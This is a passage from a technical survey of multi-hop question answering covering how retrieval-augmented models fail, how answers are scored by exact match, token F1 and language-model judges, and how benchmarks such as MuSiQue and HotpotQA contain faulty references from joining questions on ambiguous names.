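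Bad plans are a different problem, and they occurred almost entirely on questions with three or four hops. The planner produced the right number of steps for 89.4% of two-hop questions but only 66.9% of four-hop ones. Getting the number right helped less than one might expect. On four-hop questions, exact match was 35.1% when the number of steps was right and 32.7% when it was wrong, so most of the difficulty of long chains lies somewhere else. (A plan can of course have the right number of steps and still ask for the wrong things.)

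### Failing to notice and failing to combine

When a model has both gold passages and still answers wrong, it may have missed one of them, or it may have found both but failed to connect them. The log often looks the same in both cases. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, designed an experiment to tell these failures apart.

Researchers placed the two gold passages for each of 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions among 16 distractors. They controlled whether each gold passage was in the first, middle or last six of the 18 passages. They then repeated the questions with an added instruction that the answer was in two documents, identified by the numbers of the gold passages. If the instruction turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model was able to combine the facts but had missed them. If the answer stays wrong, missing the facts was not the whole problem.

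Here are the exact-match scores, in percent, for two open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. The 32B model answered only the first 600 questions.

| Position of the two gold passages | 14B, no instruction | 14B, told where to look | 32B, no instruction | 32B, told where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first six | 35.7 | 40.7 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Both in the middle six | 28.2 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 44.4 |
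| Both in the last six | 27.6 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 44.7 |
| One in the first six, one in the middle | 30.1 | 39.3 | 30.5 | 46.7 |
| One in the first six, one in the last | 29.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 | 44.7 |
| One in the middle six, one in the last | 27.7 | 36.1 | 31.8 | 43.5 |

The position of the two passages affected accuracy much more than the distance between them. Across the models, moving both passages to another group of six changed accuracy by 8.3 points on average, while moving them apart within a group changed it by 1.9 points.

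When the two passages are in different groups, a good position for one does not make up for a bad position for the other. Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 29.7% with both passages in the first six, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each, which is below the average of the first two scores. Zhang, Meng and Collier call this the Weakest Link Effect, in which accuracy falls to the level of the least visible piece of evidence. This makes sense for multi-hop questions, since a model that misses either fact cannot complete the chain. But the rule is only approximate, because on the compositional questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, all five main models scored closer to the average of their two same-group scores than to the lower one when one passage was in the first six and the other in the middle.

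Telling the model where to look raised accuracy on MuSiQue wherever the relevant passages appeared. The gain reached 11.49 points for Llama 3.1 8B when both passages were among the last six, and 12.12 points for Qwen2.5 7B when both were in the middle. These gains are an upper limit on the accuracy lost by overlooking relevant passages, because the instruction also cuts the candidates from 18 passages to two, which makes combining the facts easier.

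#### How much does noticing explain?

Overlooking the evidence explains most of the accuracy lost to distractors, but not most of the wrong answers. The 14B model scored 41.6% when given only the two gold passages. With all 18 passages and the instruction, it scored 40.7% in the best position, so pointing to the evidence recovered nearly all of the loss. But the model still got 58% of the questions wrong with only the gold passages. Some of these errors have other explanations: Zhang, Meng and Collier estimate that looser scoring would add 8 to 15 points on MuSiQue, and some gold passages lack the fact they are supposed to contain. Even so, a large share of the errors remains, and these look like the kinds that Jenkins and colleagues found by reading logs.

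A misleading instruction lowered accuracy more than a correct one raised it, at least for the 32B model when the evidence was in the first six passages. Its accuracy fell from 38.2% to 19.0% when the instruction pointed to two distractors. This matters for pipelines that highlight or reorder passages before the model reads them, because highlighting the wrong passages can be worse than highlighting none.

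#### Reasoning models

Qwen3 8B can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, it withstood the misleading instructions and, according to Zhang, Meng and Collier's summary, matched the score it had reached with only the gold text. The result is clearer on their second benchmark, NeoQA, than on MuSiQue. NeoQA's 402 multiple-choice questions are about invented news events, so a model cannot answer them from memory.

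On MuSiQue, distractors still lowered the reasoning version's accuracy somewhat. Telling it where to look still helped, by 2.6 to 5.3 points when the gold passages were in the same group, compared with 3.0 to 8.6 points without reasoning. So reasoning reduced the overlooking but did not eliminate it. Reasoning also used about six times as many output tokens on NeoQA.

### Agents that do not read, and agents that trust their notes

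In those experiments every passage was already in the prompt. Many agents instead receive a list of short snippets and must decide which passages to open, so they can also fail by not opening the passages that contain the evidence. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, found that GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting answered 617 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions without opening any passage. A judge model accepted 22.5% of those answers. When Roh and Han made the software refuse any final answer until the agent had read at least one passage, accuracy on the same questions rose by 14.9 points.

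Skipping the reading and ordinary misreading do not respond to the same remedy. Errors made after reading a gold passage generally became rarer with more reasoning effort. Skipping the reading was worst in GPT-5 mini at its lowest setting, where it was worse than in the older GPT-4o mini. In a separate test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not reliably lead to more reading. Roh and Han count a run as "after reading" once the agent has opened a single gold passage, so some of the errors in that category come from chains that were still incomplete.

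Diehl and Lim studied what happens when an agent has read everything it needs but has also written down a wrong conclusion. Their agent chooses the next paragraph using two lists, one of what it still needs to know and one of what it believes it has established. The software separately stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. At the end, a new call to the same model receives only the question and the stored sentences. In one run on the Humphrey question, the agent's notes contained a wrong candidate, but the new call worked out the answer, Mary de Bohun, from the same text.

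On 1,000 questions from each of the three benchmarks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, the method raised token F1 by 8.3 to 32.8 points over an ordinary agent. Extra reading may account for part of the gain, because the ordinary agent had six turns for reading and answering together, while the new one could read six times and then answer. Still, the result fits the Humphrey case, in which the agent already had the evidence and needed only to reread it without its own mistaken notes.

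Another approach is to make the model quote its evidence. *SupportChain* (2026), a method for small models, answers each question several times, attaches a quotation to every intermediate answer, and selects the run whose quotations are most reliable. In its worked example, one run chose the wrong leader at the second hop, from a passage that only implied the fact and concerned a meeting on a different date, and ended with the answer "Gorbachev". Two other runs found a sentence that stated the fact, took Gorbachev as the bridge entity and reached the correct answer, Pope John Paul II. But choosing among runs only works if one of them is right. Every run failed on 27.7% of MuSiQue questions, and on 52.4% of those with four hops.

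### What newer models still get wrong

Two of these errors have probably become less common. Models overlook passages less often when they reason at length, and they seem to rarely prefer memory to the text in simple cases. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage that contradicted their training in about 94% to 100% of cases. Multi-hop questions are more complicated because the model reads several passages that may disagree or omit the needed fact, and it can then answer from memory. Jenkins and colleagues still found cases of a 2026 system preferring memory to the text, though it was running with minimal reasoning.

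The mix of errors also varies by model. On the scientific questions in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, GPT-5 tended to fail because it had not found the evidence, while Mistral's model found the documents but then chose badly among the distractors. A team that switches models may therefore need to fix a different stage of the pipeline.

Models still seem to have trouble choosing between interpretations that the text supports equally well. The best evidence comes from another task, in which a model answers questions about a user's past conversations. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) attributes about four remaining failures with strong readers to the model choosing a distractor that the evidence also supports. Some depended on what the question meant, such as whether a stated plan to move changes where someone lives. In another case, two strong models gave totals of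 $720 and $220 because only the first included a fee. The reference answer was $720.

These look like the prominence and level-of-detail errors in the MuSiQue traces, and more careful reading may not remove them, because the reader interprets the text correctly but interprets the question differently from the benchmark. Having a model check its own work did not help much either. A checker that had to cite evidence for an answer or revise it corrected 3 of the 12 wrong answers that could have been corrected from the evidence. In a control test, it also revised 19 of 58 correct answers, and 11 of those 19 became wrong.

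## Scoring an answer against a reference

Every failure count so far depends on a rule for deciding whether an answer agrees with the reference. The oldest rules compare words, and newer ones use a language model to judge agreement. The two kinds can give scores more than 50 points apart on the same answers.

### Comparing words

Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. The scoring program first normalises both strings by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removing extra spaces. "The Beatles" therefore matches "beatles", but "Christopher Nolan" does not match "Nolan".

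Token F1 gives partial credit. After the same normalisation, the program splits both strings into words and counts the words they share:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the answer is "Christopher Nolan" and the reference is "Nolan", one of the answer's two words appears in the reference, so the precision *P* is 1/2. The reference's only word appears in the answer, so the recall *R* is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

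An answer that names the wrong person can get the same 0.67. "Eleanor de Bohun", the wrong answer to the question about the Earl of Buckingham's aunt, shares two of its three words with the reference, "Mary de Bohun". "George W. Bush" scores 0.86 against the reference "George H. W. Bush", his father. This kind of error is likely with multi-hop questions because their chains often run through relatives, who tend to share a surname.

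A correct answer can score badly because it is a full sentence. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how a film's director died. The reference is "stroke", and a model answered "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke". Without the article "a", the answer has eight words, and only one is in the reference. Its F1 is therefore 0.22, a third of the score for the wrong de Bohun.

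*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measures how often exact match rejects correct answers. Two language models answered questions from HotpotQA and two mostly single-hop collections, and annotators judged the answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%), even though the prompt had asked for concise answers, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment, which accepts any answer that includes the reference, rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

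Some questions look impossible only because exact match is so strict. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, found 124 HotpotQA questions on which eight open models all scored zero by exact match. In 18 of them, the problem was the form of the answer, such as "NBC" for "National Broadcasting Company", while in 10 the models named the wrong entity of the right type.

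### Lists of accepted names

The usual fix is an alias list, a set of alternative references for each question. The program compares the answer with each entry and keeps the highest score. A list with both "NBC" and the full name solves Jourlin's example.

Scoring against a list of acceptable answers requires someone to think of them all in advance, and the list can go out of date. Feng and colleagues cite the question "What is the largest city in Ohio?", whose list includes the misspelling "Clevelnad" but not Columbus, which has overtaken Cleveland. Another question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. Its list has only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so "Melbourne" counts as wrong. Feng and colleagues audited the lists for 52 questions and found 11 partly wrong.

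Adding aliases can also make the scorer accept wrong answers, because it compares only strings. If the list for George H. W. Bush includes "Bush", the scorer accepts "Bush" even when it refers to his son.

These gaps make a match much more informative than a mismatch. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five older systems, each labelled by whether it agrees with the reference list. They estimate that about 4% of the answers labelled correct are factually wrong, while about 30% of those labelled incorrect are right.

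### Scoring the evidence as well

HotpotQA also scores the sentences a system gives as its evidence. Yang and colleagues compare them with the supporting sentences that the question's writer marked. Exact match requires the same set of sentences, and F1 works as it does for words, with sentences in their place. A joint score then combines the answer and the evidence by multiplying their precisions and their recalls:

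$$P^{\text{joint}} = P^{\text{ans}} P^{\text{sup}}, \qquad R^{\text{joint}} = R^{\text{ans}} R^{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_1^{\text{joint}} = \frac{2 P^{\text{joint}} R^{\text{joint}}}{P^{\text{joint}} + R^{\text{joint}}}$$

The Mother Love Bone question has the answer "Malfunkshun" and five supporting sentences. If a system cites four sentences, three of them among the five, its evidence precision is 3/4 and its evidence recall is 3/5. If it answers "Malfunkshun", its joint F1 is 0.67. If it answers "the rock band Malfunkshun", which is also correct, the extra words "rock" and "band" lower the answer's precision to 1/3, the joint precision to 1/4 and the joint F1 to 0.35.

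The 2018 model that Yang and colleagues tested had an answer F1 of 58.3 and an evidence F1 of 66.7 on the development questions, but a joint F1 of only 40.9. Joint exact match, the strictest measure, is hard even for people. Crowd workers often disagree about which sentences are necessary, and when one worker's responses were scored against others', both the answer and the full set of sentences matched on only 52.3% of questions.

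HotpotQA ranks systems by joint F1, and *F1 is Not Enough!* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) questions whether that ranking helps people who use the systems. A system can get full credit for a correct answer and partial credit for citing one of the two supporting sentences, even if it leaves out the sentence that contains the answer. The reader then can't check the answer against the evidence. A system that answers wrongly but cites the exact sentences that misled it gets a joint F1 of 0, though its evidence would let the reader spot the mistake.

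Schuff and colleagues tested the scores in a study with 40 people. Each participant saw 25 HotpotQA questions with answers and evidence from a single source, and judged whether each answer was correct. The sources were an existing model, two versions the researchers had modified to tie the evidence more closely to the answer, and the benchmark's own annotations. Joint F1 ranked the three models in the reverse order of how accurately people judged their answers. The existing model had the highest joint F1, 52.5, and participants judged its answers least accurately. A random ranking of three models would be reversed one time in six, so this result is suggestive at best. It is easier to believe that people struggle to judge an answer when the cited sentences don't contain it, which was true of 11.6% of the existing model's answers and 1.5% of those from one modified version.

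Many recent papers skip the evidence scores. *ReSearch* (2025), which trains models to search while they reason, uses only the questions and answers of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. It reports exact match, which it calls too strict for answers in natural language, and adds an LLM judge.

### A language model as judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer, the system's answer and a list of permitted grades, sometimes with worked examples. A widely copied prompt comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reprints many of its rules. Under these rules, the judge should accept "Michelle" when the question makes the surname obvious, and "Hyoong Won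 Choong" as a misspelling of Hyung Won Chung. If the reference is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct but 113k is not. The rules don't specify when a similar name refers to a different person rather than being a misspelling, so the judge has to decide.

A judge's accuracy depends mostly on having the reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, over 500 pairs. It was 0.919 when the judge had the reference answer and 0.645 when it had neither the reference nor any background knowledge. Part of that advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer often just repeats the reference. Mo and colleagues' judge had a harder task because it had no reference.

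#### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure of a judge is the share of answers on which it agrees with people, but that share can be high by luck. If people accept 72% of answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides handed out their grades at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, gives the figures for a worked example:

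| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is 0.612 + 0.271 = 0.883. The expected agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553. Kappa is therefore 0.330 / 0.447, or about 0.74. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a human-to-human baseline of 0.801.

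The table shows the direction of the judge's errors, which can't be seen from kappa. This judge accepted about 3% of the answers that people called wrong and rejected 15% of those they called right. Kappa also depends on which person the judge is compared with. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two raters graded the same 235 responses, and a GPT-4o judge had a kappa of 0.814 with one and 0.733 with the other.

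#### How often judges are wrong

Ho and colleagues compared language-model judges with word-based scores on four reading benchmarks, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Across 1,288 human-graded answers, the correlation with human grades was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen2.5 72B. Leaving the source passages out of the prompt raised that judge's correlation to 0.91. The team had first discarded 39 of its 200 sampled questions because their reference answers were wrong, so these results apply only to correct references.

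Agreement was much weaker for occupations, at 0.35. For one question, the reference answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The judge accepted "hip hop artist", but the human annotator did not.

Feng and colleagues had annotators fact-check 384 of the EVOUNA answers without seeing the references. The table shows how much credit each method gave to wrong answers and how much it withheld from right ones. BEM and PEDANTS are small trained models that decide whether two answers are equivalent.

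| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match does far worse here than in their first test, probably because several of the EVOUNA systems are chatbots that answer in sentences. The LLM judges are too strict mainly because the reference lists omit some correct answers. For example, a judge rejects "Columbus" if the list contains only "Cleveland".

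FactForm, the method Feng and colleagues propose, accepts answers that match the reference and checks the rest against a short note. A model writes the note from Wikipedia pages that it finds using the question alone, so the answer under review cannot influence the search. This more than halves the credit withheld from correct answers, but it cost about four times as much as an ordinary judge, and a loosely worded note led it to accept force 9 as a gale when the reference was force 8. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge model, its average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges. Multi-hop questions would probably be harder for FactForm because the model that writes the search queries would have to find the bridge entity itself, a step where the systems under test often fail. The note also comes from live Wikipedia, which may contradict a benchmark's frozen copy.

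Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends on the model. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts by the open model Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA and found that it wrongly accepted 4% and wrongly rejected 1%. On maths answers, where every error involved units, the same model wrongly accepted 15% and GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10%. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges on maths and general reasoning came from accepting a wrong answer.

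#### Near misses and judges that ignore the reference

A judge should be especially careful with plausible wrong answers, such as another goalkeeper in place of Gianluigi Buffon. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested judges on a mix of half right and half wrong answers. The wrong answers were either random names of the right type or plausible alternatives suggested by GPT-5. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure entities, four open models that grade without reasoning first were 1.4 to 2.1 points less accurate with the plausible alternatives. Since only half the answers were wrong, these judges accepted roughly 3 to 4 more of every 100 plausible alternatives than of every 100 random names, provided that the two sets are otherwise alike. GPT-4o and GPT-5 lost 0.2 points or less.

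Lee and colleagues mainly studied a different failure. They replaced the reference with a wrong entity and told the judge to grade against it. An ideal judge would accept an answer that matches the new reference. With random replacements on PopQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 70.9%, largely because it rejected answers that matched. The drop disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief, which suggests that the judge was relying on parametric memory. Reasoning reduced the problem. On another dataset, NQ-Open, Qwen3 30B lost 28.9 points without reasoning and 7.2 with it. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points.

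Outdated references can have the same effect as replaced ones. A judge whose training data covers Buddy Hield's later teams may mark "Sacramento Kings" wrong even though it matches HotpotQA's reference. The random replacements were often absurd, and plausible ones did less harm (GPT-4o fell to 87.0% on PopQA), so ordinary outdated references probably have a smaller effect than the headline figures suggest.

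### Scoring a refusal

Suppose a system fails to fetch the passage about Miquette Giraudy. It can report that it did not find the answer, or it can guess. Exact match gives 0 for both a refusal and a wrong guess, so guessing can only raise its score, and a lucky guess hides the retrieval failure.

SimpleQA avoids this with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its creators read 300 graded responses, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with the automatic grader on two. From the three counts they compute the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and then take the harmonic mean of the two as a single F-score. An alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −*p* for a wrong answer. Here are two invented systems on 100 questions:

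| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted | F-score | Average points, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| Declines when unsure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 62.5 | 0.40 |

Both systems have an ordinary accuracy of 50%. The F-score separates them but still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. With *C* correct answers among *A* attempts at *N* questions, it equals 2*C*/(*N* + *A*), so one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above about half the current F-score. For the second system, that threshold is only 31%. Under the penalty rule, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% for *p* = 1 and 90% for *p* = 9. The tester can therefore set the threshold by deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

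*SealQA* (2025) applies this grader to models that search. The three grades don't show whether a refusal was justified. A newer benchmark, WebDetective, scores search, use of evidence and refusal separately.

Borderline answers are harder to grade. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) counts an answer as not attempted if it offers several candidates without choosing one, so naming the spouses for both albums called *Green* would earn neither credit nor a penalty. FactForm gives such an answer a quarter of the credit. Answering "Missouri" to the question about Lloyd Dane's county is even harder to grade. Under the prompt printed in *Cortex* (2026), an incomplete answer is incorrect and one "too vague to make a factual claim" is not attempted, so "Missouri" could reasonably be either. FactForm classes a broader place as "coarser" and gives it a base score of 0.85 if its note doesn't settle the matter.

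Poor scoring can also make a system refuse too often. Teams often use graded answers to set the confidence level below which a system declines to answer. Feng and colleagues did this with exact-match grades, which mark many correct answers as wrong. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the resulting system accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than one that used the models' stated confidence unadjusted, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the effect on overall error was much smaller and could have been zero.

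### One system, several scores

Ho and colleagues' HotpotQA results depend heavily on how answers are scored. Each model read the supplied paragraphs and reasoned before answering. Answers that matched the reference exactly counted as correct, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, graded the rest.

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
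| Qwen2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 |

Qwen2 72B answers 38% of the questions correctly by exact match and 92% according to the judge. The ranking of the models also changes. Gemma 2 9B leads by 18 points in exact match but trails by about 3 according to the judge, and Mixtral moves from last place to third. Exact match here seems to measure mostly how briefly a model answers. The judge's scores may be somewhat too high because it is lenient on occupations, but only 92 of the 1,124 HotpotQA questions in the test are about occupations, so this leniency cannot explain a gap of 53 points.

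A judge's score from one paper is not comparable with an exact-match score from another, even when both papers use the same questions. *MemRetriever* (2026), which compares search systems on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, reports exact match, F1 and judge accuracy in separate columns and uses a dash where an earlier paper did not report a comparable score.

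## Wrong entity, wrong fact or wrong reference

Even a perfect judge can only show that an answer disagrees with the reference. The system may be wrong, but the question may also fit two different entities, or the reference may be false or out of date. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can compare the entity the question means, the entity the reference describes and the entity the system used.

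### Six kinds of mismatch

In this table, A and B are two entities with the same name.

| Mismatch | Question means | Reference describes | System used | The system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A | A | A | Not true of A |
| Namesake | A | A | B | True of B |
| Misplaced reference | A | B | A | True of A |
| Ambiguous question | A or B | A | B | True of B |
| Outdated reference | A | A | A | True of A now, while the reference used to be |
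| Different wording | A | A | A | The same as the reference, in other words |

"Eleanor de Bohun" is a wrong value, because the agent had the right earl but named his mother instead of his aunt. An agent that reports Buddy Hield's current team doesn't match the reference because the reference is outdated. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of different wording, a HotpotQA question about which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers voices in French. The reference is "Salma Hayek Pinault", the full name that opens the actress's article, so "Salma Hayek" gets a token F1 of 0.8 and fails exact match.

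When the value is wrong, the reference is outdated or the wording differs, all three entities are the same, so the researcher has to check the values and their dates. A namesake error and an ambiguous question also look alike in the system's log, because in both the system used B and gave an answer that is true of B. The answer is an error only if something in the question rules B out. "R.E.M." is a fair answer to "Who is the performer of Green?" on its own, but it is a mistake in the full question, where "spouse" rules out a band. Someone who scores each MuSiQue hop against its recorded sub-question may therefore find ambiguity where someone who reads the whole question finds an error.

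A reference answer can also be wrong when no second entity is involved. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) audited InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about pictures, in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*. One of InfoSeek's reference answers gives the mass of a McLaren car as 1,302 kilograms, while the supplied article gives 1,301.

### Sorting a mismatch

A researcher can classify many mismatches by looking up the attribute in Wikidata and working back from the answer to the entity. Chen and colleagues built their AmbER sets in the opposite direction.

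1. Check whether the answer and the reference are the same thing. If they have the same Wikidata identifier, or give the same date or quantity, only the wording differs.
2. Find the first hop at which the system's intermediate answer departs from the benchmark's record, and recover the entity the system used there. The page it read usually identifies the entity, since Wikipedia articles have matching Wikidata identifiers.
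3. List every Wikidata entity that has the name in question, including as an alias.
4. Look up the attribute for each of them, with all its recorded values and their dates.
5. Note which entities the system's answer is true of, and which the reference is true of.
6. Read the whole question and decide which of these entities it could mean.

Suppose a system answers the Green question with the name of a woman married to a member of R.E.M. MuSiQue's answer is Miquette Giraudy, who is a different person, so wording does not explain the mismatch. The log has "R.E.M." at the first hop, where MuSiQue has "Steve Hillage", and the system had read the page on R.E.M.'s album. Of the many Wikidata entities called Green, only albums and other recordings have a performer. R.E.M. performed the 1988 album and Hillage the 1978 one. The question asks for the performer's spouse, and a band has no spouse, so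 the question cannot mean the 1988 album and the mismatch is a namesake error.

The verdict depends on both the log and what Wikidata lists. If the first hop had returned Nick Mason, the Pink Floyd drummer who co-produced Hillage's album, the lookup would list him as a producer of the right album but the performer of neither album, so the error would be a wrong value for the right entity. If Wikidata also listed a *Green* by a married solo singer, the full question would fit two albums and would be ambiguous.

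#### When the lookup cannot decide

The procedure fails when two namesakes share a value. Both presidents called George Bush studied at Yale, and the son also went to Harvard. Suppose the question is where George W. Bush studied, the reference is "Harvard" and the system answers "Yale". The lookup finds Yale for both men, so only the log can show whether the system read the father's page or read the son's page and picked his other university. If the reference were "Yale", a system that read the father's page would be marked correct, and there would be no mismatch to classify.

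Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding shared properties. For things other than people, they also grouped only entities of different types, because a film seldom has a property that distinguishes it from other films. MuSiQue's builders did not use these rules, so "Green" can refer to either of two albums that both have performers.

Gaps in Wikidata cause a second kind of failure. Chen and colleagues warn that Wikidata may lack a property that the Wikipedia text states. The lookup can then fail to match an answer to the namesake it is true of, and the researcher would wrongly record a wrong value rather than a wrong entity. The lookup also depends on the log, which has no page to identify the entity if the system answered from memory. The researcher then has to infer the entity from the answer.

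The last step needs judgement even when the data are complete. Wikidata can show that the answer is true of one Atlanta and the reference answer is true of another, but not which Atlanta the question means.

### How joining questions by name creates faults

MuSiQue joins single-hop questions through a shared name. If the name refers to different entities in the two questions, the joined question is about one entity and the reference is about the other.

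Suppose "In which city does Coca-Cola have its headquarters?" is joined to "Which county is Atlanta the seat of?" to make a question about the county whose seat is Coca-Cola's home city. The correct answer is Fulton County, because the headquarters are in Atlanta, Georgia. If the second question came with a passage about Atlanta, Michigan, a small community that is the seat of Montmorency County, the reference would be Montmorency County.

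Of MuSiQue's three automatic tests, only the entity linker could separate the two Atlantas, because they share a spelling and a type. Trivedi and colleagues cite the same 2020 work for their linker that Chen and colleagues cite for BLINK. BLINK ranked the right page first for only 24.6% of the AmbER questions about less famous people. If the linker assigns both mentions to the famous Atlanta, the pair will wrongly look like a match. The linker may do better when it has a whole paragraph to read, and crowd workers checked the pairs afterwards.

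MuSiQue's shorthand sub-questions also omit the code that a Wikidata triple uses to distinguish its subject from others with the same name. "Green ≫ performer", for example, keeps only the name. Some are still clear, such as "Learjet 60 ≫ manufacturer". In others, such as "UHF ≫ distributed by", only the property indicates that the subject is a film and not a radio band. Mo and colleagues counted 1,315 distinct shorthand sub-questions in the development set.

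#### Two Atlantas and two Francis Bacons

Jenkins and colleagues read 50 failed MuSiQue runs. Most failed for other reasons, but in six the question was about one entity and the reference required another of the same name. One reference chain crossed from Atlanta, Georgia, to Atlanta, Michigan. Another confused the two Francis Bacons, the painter and the philosopher. GRASP distinguished between the entities and did not connect them, so its answers were marked wrong.

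The six cases are 12% of the 50 sampled failures. GRASP failed exact match on about half of its 1,000 MuSiQue questions, so if the sample was representative, roughly 6% of all the questions have this fault. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 3% and 12%. The estimate also leaves out questions where GRASP confused the same namesakes and so matched the reference.

A less careful system has an advantage on these questions. Any pool built from MuSiQue's gold passages is certain to include the passage about the Michigan community, but it may not include the one naming Fulton County. Many pipelines pass only the string "Atlanta" to the next sub-question. A pipeline that does this would probably find Montmorency County and get full marks, so removing the disambiguation step from a system could raise its score.

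Every extra hop adds another join. If a join has a probability *f* of connecting two different entities, a chain of *k* hops has at least one such fault with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^{k-1}$$

At an assumed *f* of 3%, this is 3% for two hops and almost 9% for four. In *MARCH*, several language models labelled MuSiQue's training questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. In samples of 1,000 from each group, the ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops and the unambiguous ones 2.07. Ambiguity is not the same as a faulty join, but both become more likely as a question involves more names.

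Joining by identifier should be safer than joining by name, and *ConRAG* provides a rough comparison by testing whether the gold passages on both sides of a bridge entity support the link. The link lacked support in 189 of 3,126 bridges in MuSiQue (6.0%) and in 95 of 6,785 bridges in 2WikiMultihopQA (1.4%), which was built by software that joined Wikidata triples. Not all of the 189 involve namesakes, since a passage may fail to mention the bridge entity. Two passages about different Atlantas might also pass the test if it relies on names.

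### How often the benchmark is at fault

Vendrow and colleagues gave 250 HotpotQA questions, with their paragraphs, to a range of language models and reviewed by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. For MuSiQue, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, looked for answers that differ from the reference but have evidence behind them. They ran five search models 16 times each on every training question. A language model removed answers equivalent to the reference, and four others then voted on whether the search results supported each remaining one. *ConRAG* adds a count of questions in which at least one link has no support in the gold passages. These audits produced the following rates:

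| Benchmark | Audit | Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Vendrow and colleagues | Question is ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed | 66 of 250 (26.4%) |
| HotpotQA | Vendrow and colleagues | Reference is wrong | 6 of 250 (2.4%) |
| MuSiQue | Zhang and colleagues | Evidence supports another answer as well | 27.6% of the training set |
| MuSiQue | *ConRAG* | At least one link lacks support | 312 of 2,066 (15.1%) |
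| 2WikiMultihopQA | *ConRAG* | At least one link lacks support | 95 of 6,785 (1.4%) |

The shares are not directly comparable because each audit defines a fault differently. The definition matters a lot in HotpotQA's two rows, because clearly wrong references are rare and most of the faults are open-ended questions with more valid answers than a reviewer could list.

#### HotpotQA

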